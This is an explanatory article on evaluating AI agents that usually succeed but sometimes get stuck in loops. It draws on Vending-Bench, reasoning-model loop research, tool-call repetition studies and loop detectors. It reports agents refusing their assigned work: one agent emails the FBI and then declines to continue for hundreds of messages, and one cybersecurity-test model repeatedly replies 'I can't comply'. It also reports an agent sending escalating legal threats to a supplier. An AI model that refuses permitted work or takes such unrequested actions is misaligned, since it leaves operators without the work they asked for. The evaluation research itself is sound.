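# Evaluating AI Agents That Usually Succeed but Sometimes Get Stuck in Loops

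## The problem: an agent that usually works and occasionally gets stuck

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps: it calls a tool such as a search engine or an email account, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Some agents finish a task in most attempts but occasionally repeat themselves without making progress until a limit stops them. An early, well-documented case comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which tested language models on running a simulated vending-machine business. Every model tested stopped managing the business properly in some runs, including the two that made money in most of theirs.

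Each model started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine. It had to find wholesalers through web search and order goods by email. A second agent, standing in for a worker on site, stocked the machine, set prices and collected the cash. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a demand formula with random noise determined what customers bought. The task was hard because it was long, though each step was easy. A run could last 2,000 messages, and most took five to ten hours and around 25 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each model got five runs, each scored by final net worth, which was cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

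| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than two and a half times what the human made, but it sold nothing in at least one run. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average was above the starting $500 only because of one good run. Its other four runs failed within a few days without a single sale.

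The shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. Waiting a little would have fixed this. Instead, the model searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed imaginary executives, declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving the account, wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. It then refused to act. Whenever it replied without using a tool, the software sent the same sentence telling it to continue its mission, and the model refused again. This continued from message 391 to message 1,076, by which point its replies were empty. The worst o3-mini run began with the same mistake about a delivery. The model then spent about 1,300 messages typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not execute.

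Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns in Vending-Bench. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and Vending-Bench showed each model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its own history. If a full memory caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped at around the time it filled. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full by day 51 and its sales stopped on day 102. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory filled. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of 0.167 between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped.

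The dates are better evidence than the correlation, which depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory only on day 111, the correlation is 0.81. In a side experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory also did worse than agents with less. Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. Their figures support only the weaker claim that full memory alone does not explain the breakdowns, and the length of the input may still contribute.

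These results come from older models. The current version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a full simulated year and scores agents by their final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a rise from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead with $16,484 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026). That is still only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn in a year, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI.

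The best models now keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and the spread of their scores is consistent with that. Andon Labs lists GPT-6 Astra's score over five runs with a margin of ±$1,074. If one of those runs had ended near zero, the margin would have been at least about $3,900, even if it is the standard error of the average, the narrowest measure normally used. So none of the five runs can have collapsed early, but five runs are too few to rule out a collapse that happens once in fifty.

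### The parts of an agent evaluation

Vending-Bench has the same parts as any agent evaluation, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of them. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and a criterion for success. A run is one attempt at a task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code that let the model act in steps. In Vending-Bench it included the email and search tools, the code that cut the history to 30,000 tokens, and the reminder to continue the mission. The harness is the infrastructure that hosts the runs, enforces the limits, records events and grades the results. The budget is the limit on tokens, steps, time or money after which the harness stops a run; in Vending-Bench it was 2,000 messages. A grader scores the result, and the transcript is the full record of the run, including why it stopped.

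Scores and failures are therefore results of the model and scaffold together. They also depend on what the grader checks. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. For stuck agents, it is just as important to look beyond the end state, which can hide how a run went. For example, a final balance of $476 is the starting $500 minus twelve daily fees. Somebody has to read the transcript to find out whether the agent spent its time waiting, refusing to work or writing to the FBI.

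### Why identical runs differ

An evaluator can run the same task twice, with the same model, scaffold and settings, and get one success and one failure. Part of this variation is deliberate, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, but in practice runs still differ because servers round numbers and batch requests slightly differently each time. The environment can vary too, as in Vending-Bench, where a language model wrote the suppliers' emails.

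Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They tested each combination of model, scaffold and temperature on the whole set ten times. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, depending on the combination.

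Pairs of runs diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature 0, both runs produced the same 93 tokens about a change to Django, a web framework, before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Everything a model writes becomes part of its later input, so a one-word difference can lead to a different plan.

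Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem, and it can change the behavior of the agent being tested. With one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each attempt a task ten times and average 90. One scores 90 every time, while the other scores 100 nine times and 0 once.

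The two agents differ in standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from their average. For the steady agent it is 0. For the other, nine runs lie 10 points from the average and one lies 90 points from it, so the mean squared distance, or variance, is (9 × 10² + 90²) / 10 = 900, and the standard deviation is its square root, 30. (Software that treats the runs as a sample divides by nine instead of ten and gives 31.6.) The single failed run accounts for nine tenths of the variance.

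The second agent's results are bimodal, meaning that they cluster around two separate values, and no run scores near the average of 90. Which agent is better depends on the job. If any score below 95 is useless, the steady agent always fails and the erratic one succeeds nine times in ten. If 80 is good enough and a zero means a wiped database, the steady agent is clearly better. If somebody can easily spot the zero and rerun the task, the erratic agent is a good choice again. Two measures reflect these differences better than the average does: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do.

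High averages hide failures in current results too. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products through a long series of feature requests, then checked the finished products with 544 test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Each product had 32 plans on average, and if each plan failed independently 2% of the time, only about 52% of builds (0.98³²) would pass them all. These figures cover defects of every kind, and an agent can leave a bug without getting stuck.

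### Loops and other ways to fail

A loop is a stretch of a run in which the agent repeats text, actions or plans without making progress. A run is stuck if the agent does not recover from a loop before the run ends. Repetition alone does not make a loop. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most profitable Vending-Bench run, the model checked its balance and wrote up the results every day, and it ordered more goods when stock ran low. The wording can also change during a loop. Claude 3.5 Haiku once emailed a supplier day after day about goods that had in fact arrived, cutting the notice it gave of legal action from 30 days to one second, while the business made no progress.

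A slow but productive search can look much like a loop from outside, since both use up the budget. A coding agent that runs the same tests forty times is searching productively if the number of failing tests drops from twelve to two, but it is in a loop if the number stays at twelve and it keeps trying the same two edits.

A wrong answer is easier to recognize. The agent finishes and submits bad work, like the misplaced Django patch. An agent gives up when it stops trying even though it could continue. One Gemini 1.5 Pro run in Vending-Bench did this, lamenting that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. In a crash, the software itself breaks, for instance because a server stops responding, and the agent cannot finish.

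Real runs can combine these failures. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run in which the agent contacted the FBI started with a factual mistake, turned into giving up, and became a loop only because the scaffold kept sending its reminder. If the agent had been able to resign, the same behavior would have been classified as giving up. Agents also get out of some loops. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure at message 245 and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread an old email, worked out from the date that its goods had arrived after it tried to restock, and started selling again.

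Newer models still produce cases that are hard to label. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven frontier models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to earn money, and together earned nothing. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Bottleneck Labs calls these "endless sleep loops", and the label may fit some of them. But an evaluator can't tell from the hours asleep alone whether an agent has a reason to wait, such as replies to offers it has sent, or has run out of ideas and given up.

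An evaluator who finds nine good runs and one bad one needs to work out what kind of failure occurred, how often it happens, and what it reveals about the model, in that order. The failure rate means little until the evaluator has defined what counts as a stuck run and excluded the runs that the test itself broke. A conclusion about the model requires both the kind of failure and its rate, because a single strange transcript could come from a recurring behavior, a rare accident, or a bug in the scaffold.

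## Why models fall into loops, and whether the loop causes the failure

A model can fall into a loop while generating text, even without tools or a scaffold. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, giving 1,200 responses per model at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times.

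All nine models looped at temperature 0, and within a family the smaller ones looped more. Among three Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, the one with 7 billion in 49%, and the one with 32 billion in 37%. The best clue to the cause comes from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained to imitate QwQ-32B's written reasoning, a method called distillation. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in 4%. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would also loop in about 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that the extra loops come from errors in learning.

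Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 problems that were hardest for it and on 13% at the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, however, looped more on easier ones. They often reached the answer, started to present it, and then repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end. They reached the answer more often on easy problems, so they had more chances to get stuck this way.

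### How a hard step loses to an easy one

Suppose a model can continue its reasoning either by taking the next real step, which depends on the details of the problem, or by doing something that nearly always fits, such as restating a known fact. Pipis and colleagues show that the model can come to prefer the restatement even if the real step was more common in its training data.

Their Proposition 3.1 describes an extreme case in which a learner cannot tell apart *n* equally common kinds of situation. Each kind has its own correct step, which is hard. In every situation, the training data shows the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, which is the same everywhere, with probability p. The learner that fits the data best then gives the easy step probability p and each of the *n* hard steps probability (1 − p)/n.

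The proof is short. Write q₀ for the probability that the learner gives the easy step and qᵢ for the probability it gives hard step i. Training minimizes the average loss

−p · log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) · (log q₁ + … + log qₙ),

while all the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another cannot lower the loss. This requires the ratio of each step's weight to its probability to be the same for all steps, so p/q₀ = ((1 − p)/n)/qᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and so do the probabilities, so the common ratio is 1. This gives q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

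With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step keeps its probability of 0.3, while the five hard steps that the model confuses share the remaining 0.7 and get 0.14 each. The correct step appears 70% of the time in the training data, but the easy step is now the model's most likely option, so at temperature 0 the model always picks it. If the easy step leads back to the same point, the model makes the same choice again. For p = 0.3, the easy step becomes the most likely option once the model confuses three or more hard steps.

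Real models can usually tell situations apart to some extent, so the proposition is best read as the limit of a tendency. To see whether the tendency shows up in a trained network, Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle with the same numbers. A start point leads to a junction with five paths, and one of them ends at the goal. The training examples move toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard to learn. A small model with 85 million parameters, run at temperature 0, tended to bounce between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of puzzles, although picking a path at random would have reached it in 20%. With shorter paths, which make the junction easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared. (Pipis and colleagues later retrained these small models to correct a software error. The main conclusions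 held.)

In a similar AIME transcript, OpenThinker3-1.5B was given a problem that randomly pairs twelve letters into six two-letter words, and it kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and let both the student and the teacher continue from there. At temperature 0, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's five did. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's 50 continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's 50. This is a single problem, but it fits the proposition well, because useful next steps existed and the student assigned them very little probability.

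### Errors that come back and repetition that feeds itself

In another AIME transcript, the same model made progress but kept making the same mistake. It had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. It reached a contradiction, started the analysis over, made the same error, and reached the same contradiction several more times.

A variant of the puzzle reproduces this pattern. Its training examples pick each of the five paths equally often and go back to the start after a dead end, so no single choice is hard to learn. A perfect learner would give each path a 20% probability. The trained model's probabilities were off by up to about five percentage points, and tended to be off in the same direction each time it came back to the junction. At temperature 0 the model picks the most probable path, so a small bias is enough to decide every choice.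 The model visited its most-used path 11.84 times per puzzle on average and reached the goal in only 44% of puzzles.

The model's top-ranked option stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits, and its second-ranked option stayed the same in 60%. The model never takes its second-ranked option at temperature 0, so copying its own last choice cannot fully explain the repetition. At least part of the bias toward the same options comes from what the model learned in training. Pipis and colleagues call the resulting repeated mistakes temporally correlated errors. For an evaluator, this means a fresh start within the same run is not an independent second attempt.

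Once a loop has started, repetition also reinforces itself. In both AIME transcripts, the probability of the most likely next token rose toward 1 as the final loop continued, so the model became less likely to leave it. A tiny amount of repetitive training text may be enough to cause this. When Pipis and colleagues made one in 1,000 training examples of the hard-junction puzzle a pure loop, the probability of jumping back to the start rose toward 1 over repeated visits. Without those examples, it did not build up this way.

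### Why a higher temperature reduces loops without curing them

Looping fell in all nine models as the temperature rose, and the numbers from Proposition 3.1 show why. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to an easy step with probability 0.3 and five hard steps with probability 0.14 each. It assumes the model faces the same choice with the same probabilities every time.

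| Temperature | Easy step | Correct hard step | Easy step ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | certain |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% | 1 in 170,000 |

Long loops become very rare, but at temperature 1.0 the model still takes the correct step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% in the training data. If every other choice leads back to the same point, the model needs about seven tries on average instead of 1.4. Raising the temperature further hardly helps, because with six options and the easy one more likely than the correct one, the probability of the correct step can't exceed one sixth.

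The results from the trained puzzle models are consistent with this. In a version of the hard-junction puzzle where the training examples sometimes explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1.0 averaged 67.4 steps per walk, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal in 72% of puzzles. In the puzzle with equally good paths, where the learned probabilities were only slightly off, temperature 1.0 fixed the problem. The walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.56 steps compared with 29.92), and the model nearly always reached the goal.

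The AIME results look more like the hard junction. The loops mostly disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Testing at a high temperature can therefore hide a weakness, because the model wastes tokens instead of looping.

### Agents that repeat a call after it has failed

Scaffolds usually add an agent's failed tool call and its error message to the transcript, which is meant to get the model to try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this works on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, mainly in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan prepared situations in which a particular call was bound to fail, and compared the probability that the model would write that call before and after the transcript recorded the failure.

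In all six models, the record made the failed call more likely on average. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of probability rose from 6% to 54%. At temperature 0, the models would have written exactly that call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The two smallest models repeated the call in over 40% of cases, while two of the larger ones never did.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral "Call recorded." The failed call still became much more likely, and this accounted for 83% of the effect. So most of the harm seems to come from having the text of the call in the transcript, where the model can copy it. The wording of the error message hardly mattered. This is close to the self-reinforcing repetition that Pipis and colleagues saw in the AIME transcripts, except that here the agent has also been told that the call failed.

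Deleting failed attempts to stop a model from repeating them made the problem worse in a test by Gumaan, who let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks at temperature 0. With the usual transcript, 31% of the model's failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failed action. With the failures deleted, 80% were, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the bad call and made the same call again. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure reduced the share to 16%.

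In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that missing records had a similar effect in larger models. Their main test is CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that an agent solves through many small tool calls. They define a loop as a call that exactly repeats an earlier one and gets exactly the same result, so a single repeat counts. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history and in 57.3% when the scaffold summarized everything beyond about 4,096 tokens.

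Chen and colleagues tested this directly by removing the record of the last completed call at 300 points taken from such runs. The model repeated the call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept.

A record raises repetition in Gumaan's study and lowers it in Chen and colleagues' study, probably mostly because the two studies started from different kinds of calls. Gumaan prepared calls that the models would rarely have written unprompted, so there was a lot of room for copying to make them more likely. Chen and colleagues looked at calls that the model had just chosen and was inclined to choose again. There, the record mainly showed that the work was already done. Gumaan's result with deleted failures also fits this explanation.

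### Answer thrashing

Some loops continue even though the model correctly identifies the error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "answer thrashing" in its model welfare chapter, and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on it. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, the behavior occurred during training. The model tried to write a particular word or number, wrote a different one, pointed out the mistake, and made it again, while its text expressed confusion, anger and distress.

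According to the notes, the model recovered in most cases and went on to do its task, but occasionally it gave up and submitted an empty answer. "Most cases" is too vague to use as a recovery rate, and behavior during training is weak evidence of how often a released model does the same. Still, the description weakens a common explanation of loops, that the model hasn't detected its error. The pattern looks more like the correlated errors in the puzzle, where each new attempt has the same bias, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

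### Does the loop cause the failure?

Runs with loops fail more often. Chen and colleagues compared them with loop-free runs in six models, all with summarized histories:

| | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
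| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

The gap in failure rate between Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping and loop-free runs doesn't show that the model would fail far less often if it stopped looping. Each model attempted each task once, so the looping and loop-free runs are on different tasks. If hard tasks produce both loops and failures, looping runs will fail more often even if the loops do no harm.

An invented example shows how large that gap can get. Suppose an agent fails 60% of the time on a test's 100 hard tasks and 5% of the time on its 200 easy ones. It loops on 75 of the hard tasks and 25 of the easy ones, and looping has no effect on success. About 46 of the 100 looping runs fail (75 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.05), or 46%, and about 24 of the 200 loop-free runs fail (25 × 0.6 + 175 × 0.05), or 12%. These rates are nearly the same as the real figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though looping causes none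 of the failures in this example.

Failure can also come before the loop. Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 4% of its first five steps but in 43% of steps 15 to 19, among runs that got that far. Because a run ends when it succeeds, the runs that reach these later steps tend to be the ones that were already going badly.

### What happens when someone removes the loops

Experiments that suppress repetition give better evidence than this comparison, and their results are mixed. Gumaan blocked Qwen2.5-0.5B from writing any call that had already failed in the same run. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 8% of failed actions, but the success rate stayed at 42%. The outcome didn't change on any task, although with 24 tasks the experiment could easily have missed an effect on one task in ten.

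In one pair of runs, the agent had to write a converted distance to a file. Without the ban, it sent the same invalid call five times. With the ban, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. It no longer repeated itself exactly, but it was no closer to a working call. For this agent, the loop looks like a symptom. The agent also often failed in ways unrelated to repetition. For example, 18% of its actions were ordinary sentences where the scaffold expected a tool call.

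By contrast, when the agent was given a plain instruction not to repeat failed calls, success rose from 42% to 58%, but Gumaan found no clear drop in repeats. This result also comes from only 24 tasks, but it suggests that success can change for reasons other than the number of loops.

Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses any repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Executed loops fell from 57.3% to 5.7% of runs, while success went from 25.1% to 25.3%. This is weak evidence that loops are harmless, because the blocker barely changed what the agent tried to do. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, against 69.8% without the blocker, and it used about as many steps. An agent that uses up its steps on refused calls is effectively still in a loop, so we can infer little from this result about how well the agent would do if it tried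 something else.

Training changes the choices themselves. The DeLoop method finds a point where the agent repeated a call, takes the first later action in the same run that broke the loop, and trains the model to prefer that action in the original situation. The results depend on the size of the model:

| | Runs with a loop, before and after training | Success, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
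| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

For the 8B model, most of the loops look like wasted steps. The trained version answered 164 of the 300 test tasks within four steps on average. On those tasks, both the trained and untrained versions solved 30.1% of their runs, but the trained version took 2.7 steps and the untrained version took 13.0. The larger models gained about seven points each. A plausible reading is that escaping a loop frees up an agent's budget, which helps only if the agent can otherwise do the task.

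This reading calls for caution for two reasons. First, the training changed more than looping. At points where the untrained 8B model had looped, the trained one submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Second, the 8B result is not very stable. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the same method raised success from 11.5% to between 15.6% and 23.4%, depending on how many examples Chen and colleagues used. However, training on random pairs of actions from the same runs barely changed either looping or success, so the gains do seem to depend on examples of loops.

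Qwen3-8B both looped more and succeeded more on CodeGym at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. Loops rose from 57.3% to 63.3% of runs, and the success rate rose from 25.1% to 29.3%. This was a single pass over 300 tasks, so the differences may be chance. The AIME results would suggest fewer loops at the higher temperature, but these runs show no sign of that, perhaps because an agent can vary its wording and still send the same call.

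In a robotics experiment, an agent looped less and succeeded more often when some of its feedback was false. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave GPT-4o a simulated lockbox, a puzzle with four movable parts that block one another in ways the agent must discover. After each action, the simulation had a set probability of reporting the opposite of the actual result. They ran 30 trials at each of seven probabilities. GPT-4o opened the box in 23.3% of trials when all reports were accurate and in about two thirds of trials when 40% were false.

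A loop here is a sequence of at least three actions that occurs more than once in a trial. Loops were also least common at 40% noise, where they were about a quarter less frequent than without noise. Loops and success were correlated at −0.69 across the experiment. When an attempt to move a part fails, the box stays as it was, so an agent that gets accurate reports sees the same state again, with little to prompt a different action. A false report changes what the agent sees and may lead it to try a new action.

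Zenkri and Brock present this as a candidate mechanism, and the data don't support a stronger claim. The noise altered everything the agent believed about the box, so it could have improved the search in ways mostly unrelated to loops. Success may also reduce loops, since a trial that ends early leaves less time for a sequence to repeat.

### Comparing runs of the same task

To separate cause from symptom, an evaluator can run each task many times and compare looping runs with loop-free runs of the same task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. In the invented example above, the gap between 46% and 12% disappears among the hard tasks, where the agent fails 60% of the time with or without a loop.

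Runs of the same task can still differ in ways that affect both looping and success. In the Vending-Bench run with the messages to the FBI, the mistake about the delivery led to both the failed restocking and the loop. Runs without the mistake would probably have done better, but this wouldn't show that the repetition itself caused the failure.

A stronger test starts from a single run. The evaluator saves the transcript and the state of the environment just before the first repeated action and makes, for example, 80 copies. In 40 of them, the agent continues unaltered. In the other 40, the evaluator replaces the next action with a different reasonable one and then leaves the agent alone. If 8 of the unaltered copies and 26 of the altered ones succeed, repetition was the main obstacle. If only 9 of the altered copies succeed instead, the agent was already likely to fail before it began repeating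 itself. The result applies only to that point in that run, so the evaluator needs to repeat the test at several points before drawing a general conclusion.

The replacement should be an action the agent could have produced itself. An action written by a stronger model could contain an insight the agent lacked, so success would be weak evidence that the loop caused the failure. A good candidate is the first action that broke a loop later in the same run, as long as it makes sense at the earlier point. Chen and colleagues used such actions for training.

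The point at which the evaluator cuts the run also matters. On the divisibility problem, Pipis and colleagues let the teacher take over from the student at two different points. When it took over at the first contradiction, the teacher corrected the mistake and solved the problem in all five continuations at temperature 0. When it took over much later, after the student had repeated itself several times and entered another loop, all five continuations got stuck in that loop too. The two cuts fall at different stages of the problem, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a long loop can itself do harm by leaving a transcript that even a more capable model struggles to escape. Cutting the same run before the first repeat and again after the tenth would show how much the chance of success falls in between.

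## Defining a loop and finding it in transcripts

Comparing looping runs with loop-free ones requires a rule for telling them apart, and two reasonable rules can give very different counts for the same transcripts. Before counting loops, an evaluator should write down what qualifies as one, choose a detector that fits the definition, and check the detector against human labels. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same order for studying any behavior in transcripts, and also advises reading some transcripts before deciding what to look for.

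The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. Its researchers read a sample of failed runs and noticed that one model kept repeating its tool calls and comments. When they measured the length of the transcripts, they found that about 30% of another model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically sent through the tool for submitting answers. The model was refusing the task, but a detector for repeated text would flag these runs as loops.

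A usable definition must specify what repeats, how often, over how many steps, and what counts as progress. For a coding agent, it could read: "The agent runs the same command at least three times within 20 steps, and neither the files nor the test results change in between. The loop ends when either of them changes." Most detectors only check for repetition, so the evaluator usually has to add a check for progress. Fixing the definition before counting loops matters because small changes, such as requiring three repeats instead of two, can favor one model over another. An evaluator who has already seen the counts may unintentionally pick the more convenient version.

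The evaluator also has to decide which runs to include. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before the analysis. Doing the same here could discard looping runs, because some harnesses may mark a run as incomplete if it repeats itself until a time limit.

### What a detector can look for

| What repeats | Typical rule | What it misses | What it flags wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
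| Text | A phrase repeats at least three times at the end of the output | Long passages that repeat with small changes | Separator lines and blank table rows |
| Tool call | The same tool and arguments three times in a row | Reworded retries, or switching back and forth between two calls | Polling, such as checking whether a build has finished |
| Reasoning | Two consecutive plans share more than 75% of their words | The same plan in new words | Stock sentences before different actions |
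| State | The agent returns to a state it has already been in | Useless actions that change something trivial, such as a log file | Sensible backtracking after a dead end |
| Approach | A language model judges that the agent is stuck on one strategy | Patterns spread over a long transcript | A slow search that is working |

Text repetition is the easiest to find, but exact matching is often too strict. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies Google's Gemma 4 models, which tend to get stuck when asked for long lists. When asked for all 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. No two lines were identical because the line numbers kept changing, so the paper's detector removes list markers and ignores capitalization. It flags four identical lines in a row. It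 also flags any exact sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output, whereas Pipis and colleagues required 20 repeats.

For tool calls, the main choices are how far back to look and whether to compare the results. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint and keeps the last 20. This check catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. Its developers added it after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Looking back over 20 calls also catches an agent that alternates between two calls, which a rule that looks only for consecutive repeats misses.

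A fingerprint that leaves out the call's result will also flag useful calls. Chen and colleagues found that 35.5% of Qwen3-8B's steps on CodeGym repeated an earlier call, but about 30% of these repeats returned something new. An agent that rereads a file after changing it is checking its work, so Chen and colleagues also compare the results.

Comparing results can still mistake polling for a loop. If a build takes ten minutes and the agent checks on it every minute, the agent sees "still running" nine times. An evaluator can exempt such status checks, or count them only after the process should have finished. Comparing results can also miss a real loop when the results contain the current time, because each one then looks new.

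Exact matching also misses retries with slightly different arguments. Chen and colleagues ignore differences in spacing and in the order of arguments, but an agent can still search for "login", then "log in", then "login page", and get the same empty result each time. Comparing only the tool and the result would catch this, but it would also flag an agent that is ruling out one possibility after another.

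The number of repeats a rule requires also affects the count. Chen and colleagues count a single repeat as a loop, while OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, requires the same action and result four times in a row. The share of runs with a loop under one rule is therefore a poor estimate of the share under the other.

State-based rules compare the situations the agent ends up in, not the wording of its calls. In *TIDE* (2026), a return to an earlier state counts as a loop only if the agent goes through the same cycle of steps twice in a row, so turning back once from a dead end doesn't count. *TIDE* reports the share of steps that belong to loops, which makes long and short runs easier to compare.

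Even a rule that allows some repetition will flag runs that succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts an action as a repeat only from the third time the agent takes it in the same state. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, 44 of 134 runs contained such repeats, and 14 of those 44 succeeded. On a set of cooking tasks, 7 of 51 runs with repeats succeeded. The evaluator still has to check each flagged run to find out whether the agent got stuck.

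A language model judge can look for patterns that no simple rule describes, such as an agent that keeps rewriting one exploit when the target isn't vulnerable to it. Dubois and colleagues warn that these judges sometimes start doing the task themselves or report behavior that isn't in the transcript. The judges also tend to overlook things in long transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting these transcripts into parts, giving the judge examples of what does and doesn't count, and requiring it to cite the relevant passage. They also recommend repeating the validation whenever the judging model changes.

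### How the rule changes a comparison

The *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied two loop rules to the same pair of models. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part, mainly to improve their methods for testing agents. The loop counts come from the cybersecurity half of the exercise, which the UK AI Security Institute led. The other half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

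The cybersecurity tests used two openly released models, anonymized as Model E and Model F. The tasks were 40 professional-level capture-the-flag problems from Cybench and 79 mostly easier ones from Intercode. In each problem, the agent has to find a hidden string by exploiting or decoding something. In the baseline setup, each model attempted every task ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with tools for running shell commands and Python and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run.

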